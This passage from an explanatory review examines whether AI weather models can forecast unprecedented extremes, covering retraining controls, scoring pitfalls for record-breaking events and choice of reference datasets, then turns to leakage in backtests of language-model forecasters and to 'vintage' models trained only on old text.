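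The test for 2049 also has a weakness that the test for 1955 does not. Nobody has observed the weather of 2049, so the researchers compared the forecasts with the simulation that had supplied the starting states. That simulation uses ECMWF's physics-based weather model, which also produced some of the training data for AIFS and GraphCast. Rackow and colleagues suspect that this shared origin is why AIFS had lower errors for 2049 than for 2023 in the first two days. Some of the apparent skill in a warmer climate may therefore come from imitating ECMWF's model.

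Other models of the time did much worse. *Harnessing AI data-driven global weather models for climate attribution* (2024) tested AI models on the 2017 storm that led to the emergency at California's Oroville Dam, as it might have occurred in a warmer climate, and compared the results with a physics-based simulation. Models using AFNO (the network design behind FourCastNet) or a related design called SFNO lost almost all of the effect of the added warming within 24 hours. Good results from some AI weather models in a new climate therefore don't guarantee good results from others. Beucler and colleagues still list stress tests outside the range of the training data as a minimum requirement for using AI in climate models.

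### Storms generated on request

Some AI models generate possible storms rather than forecasts, and engineers could use them to test flood defences in places with short rainfall records. *Generated storm lifecycles fill the rare-event tail of short rainfall records* (Tsao, Chaney and colleagues, 2026) presents one called StormGen. It normally takes the first six hours of rain in a real storm and a short description of the desired storm, with details such as its length and peak rainfall. It then generates many possible continuations, hour by hour, on a map of southeast Texas. Its data cover only the ten years from 2015 to 2024.

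Tsao and colleagues tested whether StormGen could generate storms more extreme than those in its training data. They set a boundary based on combinations of length and peak rainfall, and withheld all 96 storm windows beyond it, including Hurricane Harvey, which flooded Houston in 2017. StormGen then generated 32 continuations for each withheld storm, and many crossed the boundary. For a typical withheld storm, 34.4% of the continuations were within a factor of 1.25 of both the true length and the true peak rainfall.

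StormGen can therefore produce storms more extreme than those it trained on. This does not necessarily contradict the result for FourCastNet, because the researchers had told StormGen to produce an extreme storm. They based that instruction on the training data and did not reveal the withheld storm's length or peak. But StormGen still did not have to do the hardest part of FourCastNet's task, which was to predict from the current weather that a storm would become extreme. A model that ignored the opening rainfall and followed the instruction would also produce storms more extreme than those it trained on. A useful control would be to give StormGen the same instruction with the opening hours of ordinary storms. If a third of those continuations also matched the withheld storms, the opening hours would have contributed little.

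The boundary also makes the test easier than it sounds, because it excludes only combinations of length and intensity. The training data could still have contained long storms with moderate peaks and short storms with intense peaks. StormGen may have combined two features it had seen separately, much as the Dubai storm combined a familiar wind with familiar humidity.

For Harvey, the researchers gave StormGen one hour of rainfall from around the time the hurricane reached land. The model generated 64 continuations lasting between 32 and 96 hours, while the available record of Harvey lasts 71. Over two river basins north of central Houston, the median continuation brought 268 mm of rain in the next 24 hours, about 60% more than the 168 mm in the reference record. The recorded value was within the range of the continuations. These results don't fully support the abstract's claim that the model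 "successfully reconstructed" Harvey's rainfall totals for the area.

StormGen generally makes storms too long and too wet. Tsao and colleagues say its output needs calibration before anyone uses it to estimate how often such storms occur. They also report that extra storms fill gaps in a short record of floods, but they tested this with altered versions of recorded storms instead of StormGen's output, so the result isn't evidence about StormGen.

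Ten years of rainfall records are too short to show how often a once-in-a-century storm should occur. Lancelin, Wikner and colleagues (2025), in *AI-Boosted Rare Event Sampling to Characterize Extreme Weather*, avoided this problem by treating a simulated climate as the truth. They trained an AI model on 100 years from a simple physics-based climate model, then compared the heatwaves it generated with those in 50,000 runs of the climate model. The AI model misjudged the frequency even of heatwaves that occur about once a decade. The 100 years of training data would contain around ten of these, so a shortage of examples cannot fully explain the error. The AI model's estimate was correct for heatwaves in France that occur about once in 2,000 years, but only because the curve of its estimates happened to cross the true curve there, so testing that case alone would not have revealed the model's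 errors.

The same AI model was still good enough to identify which runs of the physics-based climate model were heading for a heatwave. Lancelin and colleagues used its forecasts to decide which runs to copy and which to stop. With 400 runs at a time, they could accurately estimate the frequency of heatwaves as rare as once in 50,000 years, because the climate model produced the heatwaves.

### Which limits each design can find

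These designs can reveal different limits, and a pass in one says little about the limits that only another could find.

| Design | Limit it can reveal | Limit it can miss |
|---|---|---|
| Retrain without strong cyclones anywhere | Inability to learn about strong cyclones from weaker ones | A limit that binds only beyond the strongest cyclone on record |
| Retrain without strong cyclones in one ocean | Dependence on examples from the same region | Inability to forecast storms that are new everywhere |
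| Forecast one local record, as in Dubai | A failure of the model in use on that event | Failures on other kinds of event |
| Start from a different climate | Drift towards the old climate, or a missing input such as sea ice | Failures on rare storms, which hardly affect a global average |
| Request storms beyond the training range | Inability to generate such storms | Inability to recognise that one is coming |
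| Compare with a long simulation | Wrong frequencies of rare events | Errors that the simulation shares |

The cyclone experiment gives the best evidence about causes, because its random-removal control rules out a simple shortage of data. But like a hindcast, it tests a training method rather than the model in use, which was trained on strong cyclones. To conclude that the model in use would fail on a cyclone stronger than any on record, we have to assume that a network behaves at the limit of the full record as it did at the artificial limit of 988 hPa.

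Translocation may also explain why AI models did so well in the climate of 2049 but so badly on unseen cyclones. A rise of 1.5 °C is small compared with temperature differences between places and seasons, so most of the local weather in 2049 probably resembled weather the models had already seen elsewhere. The reduced training data contained nothing like a Category 5 cyclone. If that explanation is right, withholding one region or one year is a weaker test than it appears, and testing whether a model can extrapolate requires removing every similar event in the world from its training data and retraining it. Training each of the 25 FourCastNet models took about a week on four specialised chips.

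## Whether a reported limit lies in the model or in the scoring

Most evaluations of AI weather models have no control version to compare with, because retraining is expensive. Evaluators take finished models, pick out the extreme events of a past year and measure how far off the forecasts were. Large errors may reflect a limit in the model, but they can also come from how evaluators pick and score the events. In 2026 researchers began to argue over which explains the poor results of AI models on record-breaking weather.

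### The evidence for a limit

In *Physics-based models outperform AI weather forecasts of record-breaking extremes*, published in *Science Advances* in 2026, Zhongwei Zhang and colleagues compared GraphCast, Pangu-Weather and FuXi with HRES, ECMWF's high-resolution physics-based forecast. The researchers used ERA5 data from 1979 to 2017 to find the local records for heat, cold and wind on land, then examined later weather that broke those records.

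The AI models forecast too few records and underestimated the ones that occurred, and their errors grew with how far the weather exceeded the old record. HRES, a physics-based model, did better. Zhang and colleagues inferred that AI weather models have a structural limit in forecasting unprecedented conditions. The pattern fits that explanation, because a model that could never forecast a temperature above the old record would be at least 1 °C too low when the temperature exceeded the record by 1 °C, and at least 3 °C too low when it exceeded it by 3 °C. The equations in a physics-based model work the same way whether or not the weather breaks a record.

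Van Velthoven and colleagues ran a similar comparison for 2020 on a coarser grid. The wind broke the local record in 2,676 of 4.6 million pairs of two-day forecasts and ERA5 values. HRES forecast 4,438 wind records, and the AI models forecast between 1,096 and 1,344. Over all cases, the AI models had slightly smaller typical errors than HRES (0.57 to 0.63 metres per second against 0.65), but on the observed records their errors were larger (1.50 to 1.60 against 1.35).

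### A perfect forecast that looks too low

Suppose that on a certain kind of summer day, the most anyone can know in advance is that the afternoon temperature will follow a bell curve with a mean of 38 °C and a standard deviation of 1 °C. The forecast with the smallest average squared error is 38 °C, and over all such days it is neither too high nor too low on average. The local record is 40 °C. An evaluator who looks only at the days that break the record will find that the forecast was more than 2 °C too low on every one of them.

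| Days the evaluator counts | Share of all days | Average temperature (°C) | Apparent error of a forecast of 38 |
|---|---|---|---|
| All days | 100% | 38.0 | None |
| Above 40 °C | 2.3% | 40.4 | 2.4 too low |
| Above 41 °C | 0.13% | 41.3 | 3.3 too low |
| Above 42 °C | 0.003% | 42.2 | 4.2 too low |

The forecast is the same in every row, and no better single forecast exists. The apparent error grows because the evaluator keeps only days that turned out hotter than anyone could have foreseen, and a higher cut-off keeps only the most surprising of them. On the discarded days, those below 40 °C, the forecast is about 0.06 °C too high. There are 43 times as many of these days as hotter ones, so the errors cancel over the full set.

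Van Velthoven and colleagues give the general argument. If μ is the ideal mean forecast, Y the outcome and u the cut-off, the expected error on the selected days is

μ − E[Y | Y > u].

The mean μ includes the outcomes below u that the evaluator discards, so it must be lower than the average of the outcomes that remain. Raising u discards the lowest of the remaining outcomes, so the gap between the two averages can only grow or stay the same. This holds for days with the same forecast information, but a real evaluation mixes many kinds of day, so its error curve need not rise steadily.

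Even an ideal forecast with no limit would therefore show larger errors on bigger records, so the growth in error is by itself weak evidence about extrapolation. The deterministic AI models, which give one forecast instead of a range, are close to this ideal in one respect, because their training pushes them towards the middle of the possible outcomes.

The same reasoning explains the missing records. In the example, the best single forecast is always 38, so it never predicts a record, although records occur on 2.3% of the days. The weather is also less certain further ahead, so the average of the possible outcomes moves towards ordinary weather. In the 2020 comparison, FuXi forecast 1,096 wind records two days ahead but only 38 ten days ahead. The count for HRES, which calculates one possible course of the weather instead of an average, hardly changed.

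But selection does not explain why HRES did better than the AI models on the same records. If HRES drew a temperature at random from the correct bell curve, its draws would still average 38 °C on days above 40 °C, because a random draw is no more likely to be high on a day that turns out hot. It would be 2.4 °C too low on average, like the mean forecast, and its root-mean-square error would be larger, at 2.6 °C compared with 2.4 °C. Selection alone would therefore have made HRES look slightly worse than an ideal AI model.

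*Probabilistic AI models outperform numerical weather prediction models on record breaking heat* (Wessel, Spuler and colleagues, 2026) compares HRES with ECMWF's physics-based ensemble, a set of forecasts from slightly different starting states. When heat records occurred, HRES was warmer than the ensemble average in more than 80% of cases, while a random draw from the ensemble would be warmer about half the time. HRES may contain real information about a coming record that the ensemble average lacks. It may also run too hot in general, or share errors with the data that evaluators treat as the truth.

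### Counting false alarms

Evaluators can't tell whether a model generally overpredicts temperature if they look only at record-setting days. A forecaster who predicted 40.4 °C every day in the example would be almost exactly right on record days but 2.4 °C too high on average. Scoring only the extremes rewards forecasters for predicting them all the time, a problem statisticians call the forecaster's dilemma.

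*Can We Trust Evaluations of AI Weather Forecasts for Extremes?* (Biegert, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) scored one set of forecasts in several ways. It compared HRES with Pangu-Weather, GraphCast and a newer AI model, Aurora, on records over land in 2022. All four models started from the same ECMWF analyses, which also served as the ground truth. The name Zhongwei Zhang appears on both this paper and the original study.

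| Records | Model | Observed records missed | Forecast records that were false alarms | Forecast records per observed record |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Heat | HRES | 47% | 65% | 1.52 |
| Heat | Pangu-Weather | 82% | 50% | 0.37 |
| Heat | GraphCast | 70% | 50% | 0.60 |
| Heat | Aurora | 73% | 29% | 0.38 |
| Cold | HRES | 49% | 46% | 0.95 |
| Cold | Aurora | 65% | 22% | 0.45 |
| Wind | HRES | 62% | 62% | 0.99 |
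| Wind | Aurora | 90% | 36% | 0.15 |

When only observed record-breaking events were scored, HRES generally had the smallest squared error for heat, cold and wind, as in the original study. With a weighted squared error that also counts false alarms, it did considerably worse than all three AI models at longer lead times.

HRES forecast 50% more heat records than occurred. But it forecast about the right number of cold and wind records and still missed fewer of them than the AI models did, so a general tendency to overpredict records can't fully explain its lead.

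The weighted error also penalises false alarms more than missed records. If the record is 40 °C, forecasting 39 °C on a day that reaches 41 °C adds 1 point to the penalty, while forecasting 41 °C on a day that reaches 39 °C adds 3. False alarms made up 86% of HRES's total penalty for heat records. A city that would rather open its cooling centres unnecessarily than miss a heatwave should use a score that penalises misses more.

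Biegert and colleagues also split the weighted error into two parts. One measures how much information the forecasts contain about the outcome, and the other measures miscalibration, a systematic mismatch between forecasts and outcomes that a statistical correction could remove. The models' forecasts all contained roughly the same amount of information about extremes, though Pangu-Weather's contained somewhat less. Most of the difference in weighted error between HRES and the AI models came from miscalibration.

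An earlier paper, *Towards Fair Comparisons of AI- and Physics-Based Weather Models for Extreme Events* (Biegert, Allen and colleagues, June 2026), compared only how informative the models' forecasts were. It converted each single forecast into a probability distribution based on what had happened when the same model made similar forecasts, with the one constraint that a higher forecast could not lead to a lower distribution. It then scored the distributions on extremes of pressure, temperature, wind and rain in 2020. GraphCast and FuXi gave the most informative forecasts in most settings, and the ranking of the models changed little as the threshold for an extreme rose to record levels.

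This is good evidence that AI forecasts contain useful information about extremes, but the method can hide a structural limit in a model. Suppose a model forecasts 39.1, 39.2 and 39.3 °C for days that reach 40, 42 and 44 °C. It never predicts a record, possibly because of such a limit. But its forecasts are in the right order, so the conversion would make them nearly perfect. The conversion also uses outcomes from the evaluation period, which no forecaster has in advance. Van Velthoven and colleagues point out that researchers would have to fit the conversion on one period and test it on another to find out how much of the gain a weather service could achieve.

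### Scoring probabilities beyond the record

Newer AI models make the conversion unnecessary because they produce ensembles themselves. If 10 of 50 forecasts exceed the record, the forecast probability of a record is 20%. Evaluators can then use a proper score, whose expected value is best when the forecaster reports the true probabilities. The simplest is the Brier score,

(p − o)²,

where p is the forecast probability of a record and o is 1 if a record occurred and 0 if not. Lower is better.

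In the example, the true probability of a record is 2.3%. A forecaster who reports that figure gets an average score of 0.022, and one who reports 50% every day gets 0.25 (lower is better). On record days alone, the first forecaster scores 0.96 and the second still scores 0.25, so the second would rank higher in an evaluation restricted to those days.

To score the size of a record as well as its occurrence, researchers add up the Brier scores for every threshold above the record:

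tail score = ∫ᵤ^∞ [F(z) − 1{y ≤ z}]² dz.

Here u is the record, y the outcome and F(z) the forecast probability that the outcome is at most z. The term 1{y ≤ z} equals 1 if the outcome was at most z and 0 otherwise. Every day counts towards the average, and on a day without a record, any probability the forecast gave to temperatures above u adds to the penalty.

Wessel and colleagues applied both scores to forecasts of heat over land in 2022, made up to five days ahead. They compared ECMWF's physics-based ensemble with two AI ensembles, WeatherGen (an operational version of Google DeepMind's GenCast) and its successor WeatherNext 2. At three days ahead, WeatherNext 2's Brier score for records was 24% better than the ECMWF ensemble's, and WeatherGen's was 21% better. Depending on the lead time, 39% to 45% of observed records were hotter than every forecast in the ECMWF ensemble, compared with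 9% to 17% for WeatherNext 2.

Part of the AI models' lead comes from a fault in the physics-based ensemble that weather services already know how to correct. The ensemble's forecasts are too similar to one another, and observations lie above all of them far more often than below all of them. After a standard statistical correction, the ensemble entirely missed only 9% to 16% of records, about the same share as the two AI models. Its Brier score improved by 14% but was still worse than theirs.

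Van Velthoven and colleagues used a coarser grid for the same year, with four AI ensembles and forecasts up to ten days ahead. They also measured how far the weather went beyond each record:

depth = (outcome − record) / s,

where s is the standard deviation of the yearly extremes for that place and month. If the hottest July temperature typically varies by 1.5 °C from year to year, a July day 3 °C above the record has a depth of 2.

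For heat two days ahead, the AI ensembles' tail scores were 18% to 34% better than the physics-based ensemble's at the record and 55% to 62% better at a depth of 2. Their lead should have shrunk with depth if AI models simply stopped working beyond the record. For cold, the lead ranged from 34% to 41% at the record and from 20% to 42% at a depth of 2. The wind results were less favourable to the AI models. GenCast-mini, a deliberately small model, did 29% worse than the physics-based ensemble at the record and 37% worse at a depth of 2. U-Cast and WeatherNext 2 lost their lead on the deepest wind records ten days ahead.

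### Where the gains come from

The heat result is weaker than it looks from those percentages, because only 28 cases in 2022 reached a depth of 2. A case is one grid cell at one moment, so several may come from the same heatwave.

The scores also include millions of days without a record, and most of the improvement came from those days. A tail score for heat can improve if a model gives more probability to records that occur or less to records that don't. At the record threshold, about 99% of WeatherNext 2's gain over the physics-based ensemble came from days without a record, and its penalty on record days was almost the same as the ensemble's. For the other three models, days without a record accounted for 54% to 58% of the gain.

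The contrast was sharper at a depth of 2, where WeatherNext 2's tail score was 61% better than the physics-based ensemble's, but its full forecast distribution was 18% worse on the 28 cases in which such heat occurred. The second comparison is subject to the forecaster's dilemma, so it doesn't prove that WeatherNext 2 is the worse model. Still, a tail score that mostly reflects avoiding false alarms is only indirect evidence that a model can predict unprecedented heat, because a model that never gave such heat any probability would have no false alarms at all.

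Van Velthoven and colleagues' results for cold provide better evidence. At a depth of 2, with 203 cases, all four AI ensembles did better than the physics-based one on the records that occurred. WeatherNext 2's average tail score on those cases was 0.38 °C, against 0.74 °C for the physics-based ensemble. Its lead came from predicting the cold, since its penalty on the other days was slightly larger.

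### Two versions of the truth

Nobody measures the temperature in every grid cell, so evaluators must choose a reconstruction of the weather to treat as the truth. The usual choices are ERA5 and HRES-fc0, the starting state of each HRES forecast. ERA5 comes from an older version of ECMWF's model with a grid of about 31 km, while HRES-fc0 comes from a newer version with a grid of about 9 km, so it shows mountains and coasts in more detail.

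Van Velthoven and colleagues kept the forecasts and the selected records fixed and changed only the data they measured the errors against. The table gives the root-mean-square errors for two-day forecasts of 2020 heat records selected with ERA5.

| Model | Error against ERA5 (°C) | Error against HRES-fc0 (°C) |
|---|---|---|
| HRES | 2.27 | 0.87 |
| GraphCast | 1.42 | 1.40 |
| Pangu-Weather | 1.48 | 1.42 |
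| FuXi | 1.42 | 1.49 |

HRES scores worst of the four models against ERA5 and clearly best against HRES-fc0. The same reversal appears in the errors over all days, so it isn't specific to records. The three AI models were trained on ERA5 and reproduce its version of the temperature near the ground, while HRES reproduces its own.

HRES's advantage on wind was more robust. It had the smallest error on observed wind records regardless of which datasets the researchers used to select the records and measure the errors. But when HRES and an AI model both forecast a wind record, the AI model was closer to ERA5, so the advantage depends partly on which cases the evaluator selects.

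Evaluators often try to avoid the problem by scoring each model against the dataset it starts from. In the same comparison for 2020, this would give HRES an error of 1.16 °C on heat records and the AI models 1.42 to 1.48 °C, although their errors over all days were nearly equal. But the two datasets contain different records, so the models would not face the same test, and the gap does not by itself show that the AI models are weaker on records.

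ERA5 and HRES-fc0 differ greatly in which heat records they contain. On the finer grid that Wessel and colleagues used, ERA5 contained 622,799 records in 2022 and HRES-fc0 contained 795,818, but only 317,268 were in both. WeatherGen and WeatherNext 2, whose developers had adapted them to HRES-fc0, clearly beat the physics-based ensemble when scored against that dataset. When they were scored against ERA5, the results were mixed, and the physics-based ensemble had the better Brier score for records three days ahead. By contrast, an earlier GenCast trained only on ERA5 had a clear lead against ERA5 in 2020 and the worst results against HRES-fc0.

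Weather stations provide a more independent check, because neither AI model trained directly on their measurements. Wessel and colleagues compared the forecasts with measurements from 5,778 stations, using each station's own records. WeatherNext 2's Brier score for records was 10% better than the physics-based ensemble's at three days and 19% better at three and a half. WeatherGen's was 7% and 16% better at the same lead times. The check is not fully independent, since both reconstructions use the stations' measurements, but it is the best available evidence that the AI models' lead on heat records is not only due to the choice of dataset.

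About half of the station records were hotter than every forecast in the AI ensembles, compared with 62% to 63% for the physics-based ensemble. Some of these misses are unavoidable because a forecast for a whole grid cell can't capture every local peak at a station.

### Too many heat records or too few

The two October papers on AI ensembles seem to contradict each other about the physics-based ensemble. Wessel and colleagues divide the number of observed heat records by the number forecast and report a ratio of 1.48, which means that the ensemble forecast too few. Van Velthoven and colleagues divide the number forecast by the number observed and report a ratio of 8.31 for heat at a depth of 2, which means that the ensemble forecast more than eight times as many as were observed. Calculated the second way, the ratio of 1.48 becomes 0.68.

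The choice of dataset doesn't seem to explain the difference. Wessel and colleagues used HRES-fc0 for their figure, and Van Velthoven and colleagues used ERA5. If Van Velthoven and colleagues had used HRES-fc0, they would have counted 21 deep heat records instead of 28, and the ensemble's excess would have looked even larger.

More likely, the two teams counted different events. Wessel and colleagues compared each temperature with the record for the same hour, so a warm night could set a record. Their three-day forecasts were for midnight UTC, when it is night over most of the world's land. They found the ensemble much better calibrated by day. Van Velthoven and colleagues used one record per month for both hours they examined, which mostly leaves out warm nights, and their figure applies only to heat far beyond the record. The same ensemble could therefore forecast both too few warm nights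 and too many extreme afternoons.

The growing lead of AI models on deep heat records depends partly on the physics-based ensemble's false alarms. Van Velthoven and colleagues say some of these may reflect a mismatch between ERA5, which supplied the records, and the newer physics-based model. If that model is systematically warmer than ERA5 in some places, it will appear to forecast extreme heat there on ordinary hot days. The AI models trained on ERA5 don't have this problem.

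### Cyclones chosen because they happened

*Can AI Forecast the Extremes?* evaluates forecasts of 178 tropical cyclones, all chosen because they reached hurricane strength, so it can't settle the question of false alarms. This selection matters less for the main result, which concerns where the storms went. For about 90% of 41 storms in 2025, WeatherNext 2 gave the storm's actual position a higher probability than the physics-based ensemble did. The comparison leaves out another 12 storms from that year because too few of the forecasts contained a matching cyclone.

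The AI models underestimated the storms' peak winds. As with heat records, choosing storms that became strong makes some underestimation likely even for an ideal forecast. But the physics-based ensemble stayed within 10% of the HRES-fc0 peak winds on the same storms, while both operational AI models fell further short, so the choice of storms can't be the whole cause.

The training data may explain why the AI models forecast cyclone winds that are too weak. ERA5 underestimates these winds, and its peak winds were even further below HRES-fc0 than those of the AI models. The models had learned mostly from ERA5, and later training on HRES-fc0 did not remove the shortfall. This would be a real limit of the models, but a different one from an inability to extrapolate, since a model can reproduce its training data faithfully and still forecast winds that are too weak.

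### What a control removes

The objections to Zhang and colleagues' study have much less force against the experiment in which Sun and colleagues removed strong cyclones from the training data. Let A be the version trained without strong cyclones, B the control and y the recorded pressure of a storm. The difference between their errors is

(forecast A − y) − (forecast B − y) = forecast A − forecast B.

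The outcome y cancels when one version's average error is subtracted from the other's. Choosing storms by their outcomes may make both versions look too weak, and replacing ERA5 with another dataset would shift both average errors by the same amount, but neither can produce a gap between the versions. Both versions also had the same design and training objective, so the tendency to predict averages doesn't explain the gap either.

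The two versions did about equally well on weaker cyclones and on the weather in general, so the control probably wasn't forecasting strong cyclones everywhere, which could have made it look good on storms chosen for their strength. The experiment is therefore still good evidence of a limit in that model. It doesn't show that the limit affects an AI ensemble's forecasts of heat, which is a smoother and more common kind of extreme.

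Wessel and colleagues acknowledge that the good results for AI ensembles on heat don't rule out such a limit either. The heat records they studied were local, so the models may have learned from similar heat elsewhere. Their data also cover only one year. They recommend further experiments that remove extremes from the training data.

Combining the two approaches could settle most of the dispute. Researchers would repeat the cyclone experiment with two copies of an AI ensemble. They would remove the most extreme heat worldwide from one copy's training data and the same amount of ordinary weather from the other's. Both copies would then forecast every day of several later years. The researchers would compare the copies' tail scores, calculated against station measurements, and report record days separately from other days.

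If the first copy gave almost no probability to heat beyond its training data while the second gave realistic probabilities, the limit would be in the model, and changing the scoring method could not remove it. If both did about equally well, the case for a structural limit on heat would be weak, and the older models' poor results would probably come from their single, averaged forecasts. The same test on wind would be at least as useful, because HRES's lead on observed wind records is the part of the original finding that both datasets support.

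## What old text reveals about language models

Sun and colleagues could remove every strong cyclone from a weather model's training data because the record gives the air pressure at every moment. Text has no comparable label to filter by. Training data drawn from much of the web include accounts of almost everything people have written about, so testers can find little that is certainly new to a language model, mostly events after the training cutoff, the date at which the training data end. Testers can wait for such events, which may take years, or ask about past events and try to ensure that the model has not been exposed to the outcomes.

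### Questions whose answers already exist

Researchers usually test language models' forecasting by asking about past events, a method called backtesting, because the answers are already available. *Pitfalls in Evaluating Language Model Forecasters* (Paleka, Goel and colleagues, 2025) describes how the answers leak into such tests.

Sometimes the answer can be inferred from the question itself. If a tester in 2025 asks whether Queen Elizabeth will live to 100, the answer must be no, because she would not have turned 100 until 2026 and nobody could yet have confirmed a yes. Paleka and colleagues found that at least 3.8% of the questions in a 2024 set by Halawi and colleagues, and at least 10% in a later set by Tao and colleagues, could be answered by this kind of inference, without forecasting. Questions that researchers write afterwards from news reports can be worse, since newspapers mostly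 report things that happened. On one such set, even weak classifiers got more than 80% of the yes-or-no questions right.

Search engines can also leak later information. Many forecasting systems look up old articles through a search engine with a date limit, but today's engine ranks the results. When Paleka and colleagues searched for "wuhan" with a limit of December 2018, the results prominently featured the city's Institute of Virology, which became world-famous only with the pandemic. Models' stated cutoffs are also unreliable. GPT-4o, with an official cutoff of October 2023, gave the date of a mid-November meeting between Biden and Xi after a prompt gave its cutoff as November. The date may have been a guess, because in October newspapers were already discussing a visit.

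The usual test for leakage compares a model's scores on events before and after its cutoff, and evaluators suspect leakage if it scores better on the earlier events. *Temporal Leakage in LLM Backtesting* (Zhang and Stadie, 2026) made a similar comparison for five leading models, but used only questions whose outcomes came at least 30 days after each model's cutoff, so none could have leaked. When the questions were split by date, four of the five models still did significantly better on the earlier ones, probably because a model has better information about the month after its cutoff than about the following year.

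A small leak can do a lot of damage. Zhang and Stadie assume that leaked information pulls an honest forecast h part of the way, w, towards the outcome y:

forecast = (1 − w) × h + w × y.

If leaked knowledge of the outcome moves a forecast a fraction w of the way to the right answer, the squared error becomes (1 − w)² times what it would have been without the leak. Suppose a model without the leak would give a 40% chance to an event that happened, a squared error of 0.36. A leak that moves the forecast halfway to 100% makes it 70% and cuts the squared error to 0.09, a reduction of three quarters.

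Zhang and Stadie also prove that backtest scores alone, however many, cannot separate leakage from staleness and real skill. Outside information can help, such as an exactly known cutoff, because performance without leakage should fade gradually with time, while memorised answers stop abruptly. Another source is a second model that has certainly not seen the outcomes and whose performance fades in the same way. With these methods, they found one sign of leakage at a cutoff among current models, and no significant leakage in five models that would have looked suspicious under the simple comparison. Backtests may therefore be cleaner than many people fear, although the methods can miss small effects.

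### A model with a cutoff in 1930

A more drastic solution is to train a model only on old text, which makes it a "vintage language model", so that everything written since becomes test data. In *Introducing talkie*, Levine, Duvenaud and Radford (2026) presented the largest such model they knew of, a 13-billion-parameter model called talkie. They trained it on 260 billion tokens of English books, newspapers, journals, patents and case law from before 1931, which are no longer under US copyright. They also trained a "modern twin" on recent web text, using the same design and amount of computation.

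On standard benchmarks, talkie usually scored below its twin. Removing questions that nobody could have answered in 1930 roughly halved the gap on tests of knowledge. The two models were already similar on basic language understanding and arithmetic. Levine and colleagues suspect that the rest of the gap comes from badly transcribed text and a different mix of subjects. If they are right, the twin differs from talkie in more than the dates of its training text, so it is a weaker control than the one in the cyclone experiment.

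Levine and colleagues' programming test bears more directly on the question of hidden limits. They gave pairs of old-text and modern models a few example programs in Python, a language from the 1990s, and then a set of short problems with 100 attempts at each. The examples let the test measure how well a model learns something unfamiliar, rather than what it already knows. The old-text models did far worse than the modern ones, though they improved slowly with size.

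They solved only very simple problems. Every correct answer was either a single line, such as adding two inputs, or a small change to one of the examples. In the most impressive case, talkie was given a function that encodes a message by moving each letter five places forward in the alphabet, and it produced the decoding function by changing a plus sign to a minus. Levine and colleagues read this as a hint that the model has some grasp of inverse functions, but it could also be luck. If a model copies the example and changes one symbol, with a 2% chance of making the right change each time, the chance that it succeeds at least once in 100 attempts is 1 − 0.98¹⁰⁰, or about 87%. Knowing how many of the 100 attempts were correct would help to decide between the two explanations.

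### Surprise at later events

Levine and colleagues also took nearly 5,000 short descriptions of historical events from the *New York Times* and calculated how improbable each was to the model. They call this surprisingness and measure it per byte of text:

surprise = −log₂ P(description) / length in bytes.

If the model gives an 80-byte description a probability of 2⁻⁸⁰, that description has a surprise of 1. The average surprise rose for events after 1930, most steeply for those of the 1950s and 1960s, and then levelled off.

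That curve is not a clean measure of how far ahead the model can predict, because it mixes unexpected events with unfamiliar words. A model trained on 1930 text would give the name "Sputnik" a low probability even if it gave a rocket launch a high one. In *A Language Model from 1913*, Luo, Shinnick and colleagues (2026) trained TypewriterLM, a model with 7.24 billion parameters, on 54 billion tokens of text from 1700 to 1913. They also built a benchmark of 2,344 events between 1700 and 2025 from Wikipedia's timelines. Surprise rose around the cutoff for TypewriterLM and the other old-text models, but stayed flat or fell slightly for Llama-3.1-8B, a modern model. The rise therefore reflects the older models' lack of later text, rather than recent events being harder to predict as text in general.

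This measure of surprise mainly reflects which years the training data cover. Liu (2026), in *Lüshi-1840*, trained a model on Classical Chinese books with an intended cutoff of 1840. The model's surprise, relative to a modern model's, was 1.38 times as high for events after 1840 as for events up to 1820. But the rise began before 1840, because most of the court chronicles in the training data end in 1820. Liu then trained smaller models that differed only in their data. Adding later court records lowered the ratio from 1.33 to 1.16, and the two models' surprise began to differ for events in the 1820s, when the added records start. A model can therefore score well on this measure for some later year without any foresight.

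Single forecasts are even harder to interpret. According to The Decoder's *Here is what an LLM that knows nothing after 1930*, talkie generated text that called a second world war unlikely because "the madness of 1914-1918 has passed away", but named China and Japan, and Italy and Yugoslavia, as possible flashpoints. Many people in 1930 would have written the same. A proper test would collect probabilities for hundreds of such questions and score them against what happened.

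### Leaks, misprints and modern teachers

Training on old text has not quite solved the leakage problem it was meant to solve. When asked who was president of the United States in 1936, talkie produced Franklin D. Roosevelt's name and a list of New Deal laws. The 13-billion-parameter version also produces details about the Second World War, the United Nations and the division of Germany, although it forecast that such a war was unlikely. A wrong forecast therefore does not prove that the training data were free of later text.

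The leaks have ordinary causes, such as a modern preface in an old book or a wrong date in a library catalogue. Luo and colleagues traced two of TypewriterLM's leaks, on the founding of Czechoslovakia in 1918 and the US Civil Rights Act of 1964, to periodicals that the library had dated by their first year of publication. In Liu's first attempt, a program dated each book by the first dynasty name in its opening lines, so it assigned the works of Liang Qichao, who died in 1929, to the Liang dynasty of the sixth century.

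Luo and colleagues measured leakage by asking several models to explain events and give the year of each. They used a Google Gemini model to grade the answers. The lenient score below requires correct information about the event, and the strict score also requires the right year.

| Model | Cutoff | Earlier events, strict | Earlier events, lenient | Later events, lenient |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| talkie (chat version) | 1930 | 34.5% | 53.3% | 0.9% |
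| TypewriterLM (best recall) | 1913 | 6.2% | 20.3% | 0.6% |
| GPT-1900 | 1900 | 5.6% | 13.5% | 0.2% |
| TimeCapsuleLLM | 1875 | 0.0% | 0.5% | 0.0% |

Leakage, in the last column, is low for every model, but a model that recalls nothing will also leak nothing, as TimeCapsuleLLM shows. Leakage is therefore meaningful only as a share of what a model can recall. On the lenient score, that share is about 1.7% for talkie and 3% for TypewriterLM. Each figure rests on fewer than ten leaked events, which is too few to show that either model leaks less, but the figures do suggest that leaks are uncommon. Such tests can still miss contamination. None of Liu's probes exposed the late material that a search of the books had found, including 2,741 notes by a 1924 editor in one medical classic.

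How much it matters that later text leaks into the training data depends on the task. Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, has asked whether a model trained on text up to 1911 could discover general relativity, as Einstein did in 1915. A single later footnote describing the theory could ruin that test. The Python result is much less vulnerable, because a misdated book is far more likely to mention Roosevelt than Python.

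Transcription errors, by contrast, make models look worse than they should. All of talkie's text comes from scanned paper. In controlled experiments, Levine and colleagues found that models trained on conventional machine transcriptions reached only 30% of the performance of models trained on human transcriptions of the same texts, given the same computation. Simple automatic cleaning raised this to about 70%. Newer transcription systems make fewer errors but sometimes insert modern facts, which is worse here.

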